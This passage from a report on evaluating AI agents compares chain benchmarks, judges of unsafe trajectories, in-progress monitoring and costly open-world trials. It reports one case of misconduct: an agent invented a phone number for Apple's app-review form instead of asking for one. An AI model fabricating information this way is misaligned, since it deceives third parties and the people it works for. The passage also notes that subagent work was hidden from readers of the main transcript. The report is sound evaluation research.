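Large sets of controlled chains are the cheapest way to get many full runs. In APIFlow-Bench, a run of a 20-subtask chain cost between $0.004 and $0.17, depending on the model, so all 1,045 runs across 19 models cost about $50, not counting the work of building the chains. Wan and colleagues found that in 77% of the failed runs on the clean 20-subtask chains, the agent reached the right state but then gave a wrong or incomplete answer.

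However, the 20-subtask chains came from only eleven worlds. GPT-5.5 passed 73% of its runs on them, with a 90% confidence interval from 46% to 91%, and the intervals of all 19 models overlapped. More runs in the same worlds would hardly narrow these intervals. Wan and colleagues also tested whether each subtask could be solved, but not whether a model could solve the assembled chains, and 18 of the 226 chains were not passed by any model.

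Trajectory-level safety benchmarks consist of complete records of runs, called trajectories, that people have checked and labeled. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 trajectories, about half of them unsafe. In some, a risk appears early and takes effect several turns later, so a test of single steps could miss it. Most of the work in building the set is human labor, since five reviewers checked all of it. Testing a judge on it takes little work by comparison, because the records total only about 4 million tokens.

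These benchmarks measure whether a judge recognizes an unsafe run, not how often agents behave unsafely. A developer needs such a judge to grade thousands of full runs, but current judges make many mistakes. GPT-5.4 flagged 87% of ATBench's unsafe runs, but also about 40% of the safe ones. If 5% of a shop's sessions were unsafe, only about one in ten of the sessions it flagged would be unsafe.

Locating the unsafe step is harder still. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) labels the risky steps in runs that average 24 steps and involve no attack. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 80 out of 100 at recognizing unsafe runs, but only 36 at finding the risky steps and naming the exact type of error. Real runs may be harder to judge, because the benchmark kept only cases on which all three annotators agreed. Judging a run after it has finished is also too late to prevent harm, so *PASTABench*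 (2026) tests monitoring while a run is in progress.

The most expensive design per run is a few long trials in the real world. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) argues for such trials as a complement to benchmarks. Researchers may clear obstacles unrelated to the ability they are testing, and they read the logs closely instead of relying on a score. In the paper's own trial, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 built a simple breathing-exercise app and published it in Apple's App Store. It needed one avoidable intervention, when it couldn't find credentials it already had.

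The trial cost about $1,000. Development and submission cost only $25, and the rest paid for the agent to keep checking on Apple's review for ten days. The logs showed that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one. Apple approved the app, so a test that scored only publication would have missed the invented number. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that they may have encouraged the invention by telling the agent they would count avoidable requests for help.

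One success in one attempt shows that the job is possible, but at 95% confidence it shows only that the success rate is at least 5%. Other trials that Kapoor and colleagues survey cost from under $100 to tens of thousands of dollars, so few people can afford to repeat them often.

Reading the logs also takes a lot of work. *Transect* (2026) describes a later trial from the same project, in which an agent doing AI research started 79 subagents and the whole system generated 13 million tokens. The subagents produced 89% of them, so a reader of the main transcript would have seen only a small part of the work.

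The refund shop could measure the residual with chains and use a judge it has tested to look for violations in its full runs. It could then read a few real sessions closely to find failures nobody had thought to list, and turn those into new stage tests.

### Why isolated tests should come first

A job that needs a certain part can't succeed more often than that part does (the upper Boole–Fréchet bound), so an isolated test can rule a system out before anyone runs the full job. In the fruit-fly study, all four agents failed body tracking in all three trials. Three failures alone would be compatible with a success rate of up to 63%, but every agent's average score was below 5% of the passing mark. That was enough to rule out all four for any job that needed tracking of that standard.

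Failing an isolated test implies failing the full job only if the job needs the tested part and the test gave the agent everything it would have in a full run. An agent might fail to judge a refund because the tester left out a message that a real session would contain. For safety, an isolated failure can be enough to hold back a release if the same input will occur in deployment, even when every full run so far has gone well.

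Isolated tests are also cheap to run and more precise than tests of long interactions, as Anthropic's margins of error on self-harm showed. They can target rare combinations of conditions that full runs seldom reach. When a new version of the model does worse on the whole job, rerunning the stage tests quickly shows whether a particular skill has declined.
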